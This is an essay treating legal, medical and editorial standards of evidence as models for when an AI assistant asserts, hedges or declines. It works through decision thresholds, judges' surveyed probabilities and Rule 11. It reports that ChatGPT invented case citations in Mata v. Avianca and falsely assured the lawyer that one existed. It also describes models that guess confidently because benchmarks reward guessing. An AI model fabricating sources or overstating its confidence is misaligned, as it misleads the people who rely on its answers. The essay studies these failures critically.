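# Professional Standards of Evidence as a Model for Honesty in AI Assistants

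## What it means for an assistant to assert, hedge or decline

Courts, hospitals and newsrooms have rules about how much evidence a statement needs before anyone may act on it or repeat it. An AI assistant, a chat program built on a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text), faces the same problem whenever someone asks it a factual question. It can assert an answer, stating it as true without qualification. It can hedge, using a word such as "probably" to show that the evidence is incomplete. Or it can decline, saying that it is not giving an answer, which the technical literature calls abstention. The professional rules could guide that choice. It is less clear whether one rule could work everywhere, because people use the same assistant in very different settings, from legal research tools to health apps.

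Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the red flesh of a yew berry is poisonous. Its best answer is "no, only the seed is", and the answers it reaches on this kind of evidence are right seven times in ten. At a pub quiz, the team wants the plain answer, and a mistake loses a point. In a clinic, a nurse is asking because a child has just eaten a handful, and may send the family home after an unqualified "no". In a court filing, a lawyer wants to use the sentence to support a claim against a garden's owner, and the other side will look for its source. Is the same answer, given on the same evidence, equally honest in all three cases?

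The philosopher H. P. Grice's rules for cooperative conversation forbid saying what you believe to be false or "that for which you lack adequate evidence". *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) adds a maxim of Consideration, which forbids stating something if you have reason to believe that your listener, given what he has at stake, would not rely on it once he saw your evidence. In the paper's example, a careful woman named Norma has read the weather report and believes that it will not rain. She can tell Bob so if he is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If he is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, she should hedge, even though her belief is the same and equally justified, because she knows that her beliefs are sometimes wrong and that he would not want to risk the hike on one of them.

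The same paper ties honesty to trust and concludes that the word applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. A rule about how well claims must be supported doesn't require settling that dispute, because it relies on the probability that a claim is right, which engineers can estimate even for a program that has no beliefs.

### Lying, error, miscalibration and thin support

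A speaker lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) treats a sincere but mistaken assertion as raising no issue of honesty when it is made. The issue arises later, when the speaker learns of the mistake and has to decide whether to retract the assertion.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated system can still mislead. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model whose internal confidence scores match its accuracy exactly but whose prose presents a 70% belief as a certainty, so users who trust the prose go wrong 30% of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme cases. A model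 that reports 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration score if they are all right.

The professional rules mostly address assertions made without enough support. Such an assertion need not be a lie or even an error, since a guess may turn out to be right. In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues introduced the term "negligent falsehoods" for false statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. The term excludes unsupported statements that happen to be true, but a rule for assistants has to cover those too, because nobody can tell at the moment of answering which unsupported statements are true.

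### The assertion threshold

How much support is enough depends on what an error costs compared with silence. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and declining earn 0, and let an error cost L points. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, then answering earns on average p − (1 − p)L. Answering beats declining when that sum is above zero:

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L)

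The right-hand side, t, is the assertion threshold when declining is the only alternative. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (L = 1), t is 0.5. If the penalty is three times the reward, t is 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. At L = 0 the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues point out that rewarding declining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If errors receive no credit and declining receives 75% of the credit for a correct answer, answering has the higher expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

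C. K. Chow described this idea as an "optimum rejection rule" for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates the rule, which is that a system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining. If an error carries a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of c, the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 (the same as for L = 4 in the points scheme), and notes that the system does not need an exact probability. It only needs to tell whether p is above 0.8, so it should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

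In many fields nobody can put a value on L. A hospital, for example, has no obvious way to weigh a missed poisoning against a wasted hour of observation. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways round this. One sets a maximum error rate among the answers given and maximises coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. The other sets a minimum coverage and minimises the error rate. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, in which the system answers questions whose risk of error is below a cut-off and declines the rest. A profession that specifies only a maximum error rate, such as one mistake in fifty answers, has therefore also set a cut-off, although its value will shift with the mix of easy and hard questions.

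All of this assumes that p is accurate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, as a language model must. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will pass a threshold of 0.9 and, with L = 9, lose two points per answer on average. A threshold on stated confidence therefore works only if the model is calibrated, though calibration does not guarantee that its assertions are well supported.

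### Adding the hedge

Chow's rule covers two actions, answering and declining, but an assistant can also hedge. A hedged answer is less useful than a plain one if it proves right, because the listener has had to check it or hold back, but it does less harm if it proves wrong, because the listener was warned. The values in this table are invented to show how the choice works.

| Setting | Assertion, right / wrong | Hedge, right / wrong | Hedging beats declining above | Asserting beats hedging above |
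|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | +1 / −9 | +0.6 / −1 | 0.625 | about 0.95 |
| Low stakes | +1 / −1 | +0.6 / −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Declining scores 0 in both rows. In the high-stakes row, an assertion scores 10p − 9 on average and a hedge scores 1.6p − 1, so hedging becomes better than declining above p = 0.625, and asserting becomes better than hedging above p = 8/8.4, or about 0.95. In the low-stakes row, an assertion scores 2p − 1 and a hedge scores p − 0.4, so the same thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6.

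In the yew berry example, p is 0.7. At the quiz, asserting earns 0.4 points on average and hedging earns 0.3, so the assistant should assert. In the clinic, asserting loses 2 points on average and hedging gains 0.12, so it should hedge. The assistant therefore states the same belief plainly at the quiz and with a qualification in the clinic, and neither answer misrepresents its evidence. At p = 0.5, it would hedge at the quiz and decline in the clinic. The option to hedge also raises the probability needed for plain assertion, from 0.9 to about 0.95 in the clinic and from 0.5 to 0.6 at the quiz, because asserting must now score better than hedging, not just better than declining.

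The clinic result, though, depends on the nurse hearing "probably" and acting on it. If she ignores the word, a wrong hedge does as much damage as a wrong assertion, and at 0.7 the assistant would do better to decline. Kalai and colleagues have such users in mind when they suggest that withholding a doubtful answer may be better than attaching a low-confidence warning. They score only correct answers, errors and abstentions, which they describe as a deliberate simplification, and leave phrases like "I would guess" to future evaluations.

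### Why language models guess

Developers usually grade their models with an L, the penalty for a wrong answer, of zero rather than 3 or 9. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, give this as half of their explanation for hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

The other half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. The argument links generating text to a yes-or-no task. Anyone can use a language model to sort valid statements from invalid ones by checking whether it gives each statement more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate on this sorting task, give or take some small terms.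 If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model can't sort them reliably, so it will also generate wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. It makes few errors about capital cities because the text mentions them often.

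Even so, models can avoid guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, observe that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Later training could move a language model in that direction, but most benchmarks encourage guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an admission of ignorance, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, a model that names a random date for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and a model that admits ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth grades chat replies on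 a ten-point scale, and its instructions could place an honest "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

Penalizing errors can greatly change how models rank. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is two percentage points ahead on accuracy alone. But if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Either model would have scored higher, at zero, by declining every question.

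The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking requires L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to be greater than zero but doesn't set its size, so it is compatible with any confidence threshold between 0 and 1. For tests, Kalai and colleagues propose specifying the penalty through an "open rubric", a question that states how errors and declining will be scored. They concede that users rarely mention a confidence threshold outside a test, so the threshold, or a substitute for it, has to come from elsewhere.

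### Support that is not a probability

A high probability does not always seem to be enough to justify a flat assertion. A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize has a 0.999999 probability of losing, far above every threshold in the table. Yet many people find it improper to say before the draw that the ticket will lose, though they accept "it will probably lose". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* presents Timothy Williamson's explanation: one may assert only what one knows, and nobody knows that the ticket will lose. His critics find this too strict and require only a reasonable or justified belief. For Sanford Goldberg, the requirement depends on what the parties to a conversation can take for granted about each other's needs and the likely quality of information in the field.

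Professional standards divide along similar lines. Some set a degree of belief. A civil court, for example, commonly asks whether a fact is more likely than not, which is close to a threshold of 0.5. Medicine rates bodies of evidence, and a high rating can leave the outcome for one patient uncertain, as when excellent trials show that a drug helps half of the people who take it. Newsrooms and bar rules often prescribe checks instead, such as calling the source or opening the cited case, and a person can do all of them and still publish something false. Only a degree of belief converts directly into t. An assistant with a well-calibrated 0.95 would satisfy a civil court's standard, but from that figure alone a doctor could not learn how good the trials were, and an editor could not learn whether anyone had called the source. Similarly, until someone has looked up a source for the yew-berry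 sentence in the court filing, raising its probability does not help the lawyer who has to sign.

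## Standards of proof in court

Evidence at trial often leaves room for doubt, and the standard of proof is how convinced a judge or jury must be to find a fact proved. American courts decide trials under one of three standards. A party meets the lowest, preponderance of the evidence, by showing that a fact is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the highest.

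Courts require stronger proof when a wrong decision can do more harm. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016) describes the usual pattern. Ordinary civil cases, where only money is at stake, require a preponderance of the evidence. Clear and convincing evidence is required in many state fraud cases, for medical decisions on behalf of patients who cannot make their own, and for the termination of parental rights. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the defendant can lose his liberty.

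Preponderance is the default standard in civil litigation because it lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) explains. Judges depart from it when a statute or the Constitution requires a higher standard, and in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against someone, such as revoking citizenship. In *E.M.D. Sales*, sales representatives sued a food distributor for overtime pay. The company argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom the law exempts, but lost because it had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence. The workers defended the higher standard by arguing that fair wages matter to the public, that many workers are poor and that employers hold most of the evidence. The Court answered that the same is true in employment discrimination cases, where preponderance applies,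 and sent the case back for a decision under the lower standard.

The standard of proof only loosely matches the stakes. Ross (2024) observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that civil trials can bankrupt companies with thousands of employees or put children into state care. American courts also set the standard for a whole class of proceedings. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that it has never approved choosing the standard case by case. A claimant who would be ruined by losing therefore faces the same standard as one who would hardly notice. But the standard does differ between criminal and civil cases, so a man acquitted of assault can lose a civil suit over the same punch on the same evidence.

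Some legal systems don't use this ladder of standards. In criminal cases, continental European judges must reach an *intime conviction*, a deep personal conviction that Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) describe as essentially analogous to the reasonable-doubt standard. In principle, French and German judges need the same conviction in civil cases.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

The burden of proof is a separate rule that determines who loses if nobody proves the fact. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the employer had the burden of proving the exemption, and the parties disputed only the standard. If the judge thinks it exactly as likely as not that the representatives were outside salesmen, the employer loses because it had the burden. If the judge puts the chance at 60%, the employer wins under preponderance but loses under clear and convincing evidence.

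*The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* (Winter, 1971) describes two effects of the burden of proof. The party that carries it must first produce enough evidence for the judge to think that a reasonable jury could find in its favour. If it fails, the judge directs a verdict for the other side. Otherwise, the jury learns of the burden and takes it into account, which should put that party at some disadvantage.

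Judges may not decline to decide a case by answering *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), as Linna and Linna point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). Courts therefore need the burden of proof to resolve cases in which the evidence is insufficient. Linna and Linna warn that an AI system that decided cases on weak evidence without correctly applying the rules on burden of proof would bypass a fundamental part of procedural justice.

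A party can win even if no one has found its account true. If a jury takes proof beyond reasonable doubt to require a 90% probability of guilt, and thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty, it should acquit him, but the acquittal is not a finding that he is innocent.

### The judges' numbers

Courts express their standards of proof in words, but they sometimes have to deal with numbers. In a 2004 case in the District of Columbia, a robbery victim identified a juvenile and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence. The appeals court reversed the finding of guilt by two votes to one, partly because an earlier survey had found that most judges set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard a search for "fool's gold". The witness was also rating her own confidence,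 which equals the probability that she was right only if she was well calibrated.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* opens with this case and reports a survey meant to update the earlier one. Between December 2007 and April 2012, 124 judges at training conferences run by the National Judicial College translated six legal standards into percentages, in steps of five points. All but three sat on state trial courts. Nearly everyone present took part, but the article calls this a convenience sample, so the averages may not hold for American judges in general. The table compares them with the averages in McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982). McCauliff wrote to every federal judge in 1981 and received 195 completed questionnaires. The standard deviation measures how far the answers typically lay from the mean.

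| Standard | What it governs | Mean, *Judicature* survey | Standard deviation | Mean, McCauliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | A brief police stop or frisk | 42.1% | 22.5 | 29.6% |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 | 44.5% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil verdicts | 54.4% | 5.4 | 55.3% |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial, injunctions | 55.3% | 17.6 | not in the survey |
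| Clear and convincing evidence | Fraud in many states, parental rights | 73.4% | 10.6 | 75.0% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal guilt | 90.1% | 7.0 | 90.3% |

The surveys' results for the three trial standards are close, even though they polled different kinds of judges about thirty years apart. An older survey, Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), had similar results. About 400 state and federal judges, a third of those who received the questionnaire, put reasonable doubt at 8.9 out of ten on average. Their mean for preponderance, 6.1, was higher than in the later surveys, but the median was 5.4, so a minority of very high answers had pulled the mean up. In the *Judicature* survey, answers differed little by whether judges were elected or appointed, heard mostly criminal cases or had served for long.

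Individual judges differ a good deal from these averages, however. Of the 171 federal judges who gave McCauliff a figure for reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100%. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled the judges of his own New York district for a 1978 opinion, their answers ranged from 76% to 95%, and one judge could not give a number. In the *Judicature* survey, answers varied most for the three standards that judges apply without juries, when deciding on stops, searches and detention. Two judges who agree about the facts of a street search may well rule differently on whether it was legal.

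The survey's oddest result is that probable cause and preponderance came out less than five points apart. They are clearly different in law, because probable cause for an arrest doesn't require that the suspect be more likely guilty than not. The article suggests that the word "probable" misleads judges about this. The means alone don't show that individual judges equate the two standards, since answers on probable cause varied about three times as much as those on preponderance. But McCauliff found other signs that wording matters. Her respondents put "probable cause" four points above "reasonable cause", though the Supreme Court treats them as the same, and "preponderance" about three points above "more probable than not", though that is how preponderance is defined.

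### What jurors make of the words

Jurors set these thresholds differently from judges. Simon and Mahan played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois, then asked them the same questions as the judges. The jurors put the criminal standard at 7.9 out of ten, barely above preponderance at 7.7. They also wanted more certainty for more serious crimes, with a median of 9.5 for murder and 7.5 for petty larceny, although the law has a single standard for both. Berg's *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation* found a clearer gap, with thresholds of 92–94% in criminal cases and 80% in civil ones. The civil figure is still far higher than "more likely than not" requires.

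Several experimenters have tested whether better instructions would help. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave student mock jurors the usual legal definitions of the standards, and the choice of definition had no effect on verdicts. When they defined the standards as 51%, 71% and 91% instead, the higher figures made the students less willing to find against the defendant. Kagehiro (1990) reviewed this research in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* and reported that definitions had the intended effect only when they included percentages, with or without the legal wording. She attributes this to a percentage's visible place on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who has never heard the other two standards can't place "clear and convincing" in the same way. In one civil case that McCauliff describes, the jurors came back to ask whether they should apply "beyond the shadow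 of a doubt".

Verbal definitions can matter. In a 1976 experiment with 645 students, Norbert Kerr and colleagues varied the definition of reasonable doubt, and those who heard that essentially any doubt counted were the least likely to convict. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviews 206 studies of deliberating juries and lists definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects. Wording seems able to make one standard stricter or looser, but it did much worse at conveying how far apart three standards are. The experiments with percentages show that verdicts moved in the intended direction, but not that jurors who heard "91%" used 91% as their threshold for convicting.

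Asking jurors to estimate a probability may change their verdict. In Simon and Mahan's study, half the jurors gave only a verdict before deliberating, and 51% of them chose guilty. The others first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime, and 38% of them chose guilty. The groups had only 37 and 32 jurors, so the difference could be due to chance, but students showed the same pattern, with 20% and 9% choosing guilty. Simon and Mahan suggest that expressing a belief as a number makes people more cautious.

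### What the threshold implies about the cost of error

*Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, says that the strictness of a standard determines how errors are divided between wrongly imposing liability and wrongly withholding it. Rearranging the threshold formula from the previous section, t = L/(1 + L), gives L = t/(1 − t), which shows how a judge who names a threshold must be weighing the two errors.

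L needs a new meaning here. An assistant that declines scores zero, but a court that does not convict must acquit, and acquitting a guilty person is an error too. Let a be the harm of convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting him, and b the harm of acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting him. If p is the probability of guilt, convicting does less expected harm when

(1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to p > a/(a + b)

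This is the old formula with L = a/b. At the *Judicature* judges' average of 90.1%, L is 0.901/0.099, or about 9. Judges who convict at that level act as if a wrongful conviction were about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The surveyed judges' average for clear and convincing evidence implies a ratio of about 2.8. Their average for preponderance implies about 1.2, which is close to the equal sharing of risk that the Supreme Court describes.

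The survey did not ask judges to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, so these ratios are inferences. Near the top of the scale, small differences in the stated probability change the ratio greatly. In Weinstein's poll of judges in a single district, the lowest and highest answers, 76% and 95%, imply ratios of about 3 and 19. No finite ratio matches the answer of the 21 judges who told McCauliff that reasonable doubt means 100%. Weinstein observed that a court that demanded certainty would have to acquit everyone.

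A ratio of nine is close to the one in the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Dhami et al. trace the common reading of reasonable doubt as 90% to Blackstone, on the reasoning that ten to one corresponds to 10/11, or 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* explains that this does not follow, because the maxim, taken literally, compares how many errors of each kind a court makes, while the formula compares how bad those errors are.

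Courts with the same threshold for conviction can have very different ratios of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people, estimate the probability of guilt with perfect calibration, and convict when it is above 91%. In the first court, 900 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 100 are 20% likely, so it convicts 45 innocent people and acquits 20 guilty ones. In the second, 500 are 95% likely to be guilty and 500 are 80% likely, so it convicts 25 innocent people and acquits 400 guilty ones, or sixteen wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction.

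The article concludes that aiming for a particular ratio of errors is a mistake, but that the criticism does not rule out probability thresholds. It reads Justice Harlan's much-cited opinion in *In re Winship* (1970) the same way. Harlan noted that a lower standard would convict more innocent people and free fewer guilty ones, and argued that the choice should reflect how much each error harms society. If a developer set a target ratio of errors for an assistant, the threshold would shift with the mix of questions, as it would if the developer set only a maximum error rate.

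### Whether a standard of proof is a probability

Many lawyers and philosophers deny that a standard of proof is an assertion threshold, which is how this report has treated it so far. Some of them object to what the threshold probability would measure. According to *Laudan's Error*, the legal theorist Larry Laudan's main complaint about reasonable doubt is that it depends on the jurors' confidence instead of the strength of the evidence, so it isn't a genuine standard at all. Jurors who feel certain for bad reasons have satisfied it. A probability that tracked the evidence would avoid that complaint but still face two well-known puzzles.

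The preponderance standard can lead to conflicting verdicts when a claim has several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury, and the jury assigns each a probability of 0.7. Each part passes the preponderance test. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so her whole claim is slightly more likely false than true. She therefore wins only if the jury applies the test to each part separately rather than to the whole claim.

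The simplest reply is that the parts of a real claim are rarely independent. If the driver was careless, it may be 90% likely that the carelessness caused the injury, and the whole claim then has a probability of 0.63. This reduces the problem, but a claim with enough parts will still fail. Another reply is to test the whole claim as well as the parts. As Pi and colleagues note, American criminal law does this, requiring reasonable-doubt certainty for every element and for guilt overall. The parts must then be stronger, since two independent elements need about 0.95 each for the whole to reach 0.9. Clermont's *Death of paradox* replaces multiplication with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true and a combined statement is usually as true as its weakest part. The plaintiff's claim would then stay at 0.7. This suits vague matters such as how careless the driver was. It is less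 convincing for causation, where the carelessness either caused the injury or did not, and someone betting on two independent elements at 0.7 each would still lose slightly more often than not.

The same arithmetic applies when an assistant makes more than one claim. If an answer contains twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. A threshold for single statements is therefore a poor guide to how far a reader can trust a whole answer.

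The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the other puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers pick a spectator and sue him for gatecrashing, with no evidence except these figures. He more likely than not didn't pay, with a probability of 0.501, yet almost nobody thinks he should lose. If he lost, the organisers could sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a verdict against him seems no fairer if 990 of the thousand are gatecrashers. The lottery ticket in the previous section raises a similar difficulty, but here a man would have to pay damages.

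Judith Jarvis Thomson answered that the evidence must be causally connected to what this particular defendant did, as an eyewitness's testimony that he climbed the fence would be. Defenders of probability can reply that courts routinely rely on statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives an example in which the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. Matching hair is 40 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent, and a DNA match is 200 times more likely. Multiplying these gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, just under the judges' average for reasonable doubt. But the culprit left the hair and the DNA at the scene, so Thomson could accept them as evidence about him. The example shows that statistics can help to build a case against an individual, but it doesn't justify a verdict based on the attendance figures alone.

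Assistants are prone to this kind of inference. If 80% of surgeons in some specialty have faced a lawsuit, an assistant asked about a named surgeon in that specialty could assert that she has been sued. Such answers would be right 80% of the time, but the assistant would have no evidence about her in particular.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject thresholds altogether. On their relative plausibility theory, fact-finders compare the two sides' explanations and ask whether one is sufficiently more plausible than the other, based on qualities such as coherence, simplicity and how much of the evidence each covers. This handles both puzzles fairly naturally. Jurors who compare whole stories have no reason to multiply the probabilities of separate elements. The rodeo figures fit the story that the man did not pay only slightly better than the story that he did, so they do not make it sufficiently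 more plausible.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two theories are compatible, because the plausibility theory describes the task and probability supplies a method for carrying it out. He relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that degrees of plausibility must behave like probabilities if they meet some modest demands, for example that the order in which someone considers the evidence should not affect the conclusion. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other given the evidence. The calculation can also account for simplicity. If the defence says that six unconnected strangers committed a murder together, the coincidences this requires make its explanation less probable.

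The reconciliation raises problems that Lazic does not fully resolve. If relative plausibility is only a matter of odds, the gatecrasher problem returns, since 990 gatecrashers among 1,000 spectators give odds of 99 to 1 against the man unless the rules of evidence exclude the figures. Lazic also allows the competing explanations to leave out other possibilities. Suppose a faulty heater has a 0.3 probability of having caused a fire and a cigarette 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 spread over causes that neither side has raised. The heater is three times as plausible as the cigarette but probably did not cause the fire. An assistant asked to choose between the two explanations can safely report which is more plausible, but if it asserted that the heater caused the fire, it would be wrong seven times in ten.

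### What carries over to an assistant

The preponderance standard suits civil cases because the judge has to rule for one side. After an accident somebody has to bear the loss, so a judge who is 55% sure that one side is right does best to rule for that side. An assistant that is equally sure of a claim can say "probably", ask for more information or decline to answer. If its developers copied the civil standard directly, it would assert anything more likely than not. That threshold is too low in almost any setting where a hedge is useful.

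The distinction between "not proved" and "false" is easier to borrow. If a user asks whether a herbal supplement damages the liver and the assistant finds no good studies, it can say that nobody has shown that the supplement does. The lack of studies does not support the claim that the supplement doesn't damage the liver. A court avoids this mistake because the burden of proof determines how it handles an unproved allegation, so nobody has to declare the opposite true.

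Courts also hear from an opponent who has every reason to look for what the other side left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil about Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of murdering her two infant sons. In their model, the probability of guilt is 70% given the incriminating evidence from her trial, but it falls to less than half of one percent when the later discovery that one of the boys had signs of disease is included. An assistant usually works from one person's version of events. A tenant who describes a quarrel with a landlord may leave out the letter that explains the landlord's conduct, and an assistant that treats the description as complete will be too confident. It can allow for this by making its answer conditional. "If the lease says what you describe, he broke it" gives a view of the law without judging the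 landlord's side of the story.

American law also offers a partial answer to whether the standard should change with the domain. The standard depends mainly on what a decision will do to someone, and much less on the subject. A forged signature must be proved to a different standard in a contract dispute, an action to strip someone of citizenship, and a prosecution. A legal research tool would receive questions about all three, so its deployment domain would not be enough to choose a threshold. Courts do not, however, adjust the standard to the individual litigant, whereas the scoring rule in the previous section would adjust it to each listener. An assistant that cannot tell a quiz team from a nurse may likewise have to use one threshold for each kind of question.

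## Lawyers' duty to check what they file

The separate rules that limit what lawyers may claim are a closer model for an AI assistant than the standard of proof, which judges and juries use to decide when to accept a claim. Like a lawyer, an assistant answering a question makes a statement, and someone else decides whether to act on it.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule on checking filings in civil cases in American federal trial courts. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every paper that goes to the court. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that evidence supports both its factual claims and its denials of the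 other side's claims.

The rule still lets a signer make a factual claim without evidence if she specifically identifies it as likely to have support after further investigation or discovery, the stage when each side must hand over documents. For example, a patient burned during surgery might allege this way that the hospital skipped a machine's maintenance, because only the hospital has the records. A signer may also deny a claim because she lacks information about it, if she says that is the reason.

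The rule lets lawyers hedge a factual claim, but they must do more than label it as probable. According to the committee's notes on the 1993 version, the label does not excuse anyone from investigating first, and a party who fails to find the evidence must stop pressing the claim. There is no such exception for citations, because a lawyer can look up a case before she cites it.

Rule 11 does not set an assertion threshold either. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel quotes earlier decisions under which a merely incorrect statement of law is not punishable and a long-shot theory may be acceptable. A lawyer may therefore file an argument that has a 10% chance of winning, but she may not cite a case that doesn't exist, even to support a sound argument. The duty continues after filing, so she violates the rule if she keeps defending a claim after learning it has no merit.

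### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wrote the reply. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it.

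The firm's research service gave Schwartz limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on such claims. When he asked for supporting cases, it made them up. He never had the full text of any of them. LoDuca read the filing for style and did not open any of the cases.

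Avianca's lawyers answered that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The judge couldn't find several either and ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two leading legal databases. That answer didn't verify the case, because it came from the same unreliable source.

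Judge Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without making any inquiry, though a poor inquiry might only have been unreasonable. He found that Schwartz also acted in bad faith, because Schwartz had strong reason to suspect that cases were missing and avoided confirming it. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He added that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's response.

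The reply also misused real cases. According to Castel, only one of them fully supported the point the lawyers cited it for, and a second did so in part. Checking only that each case existed would not have caught this misuse.

### Later cases and guidance

Schwartz used a general chatbot that he barely understood, but lawyers have since had trouble with professional tools too. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

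A court can act on fictitious citations without establishing that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little, denied using generative AI for that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. The court did not determine their origin. It struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

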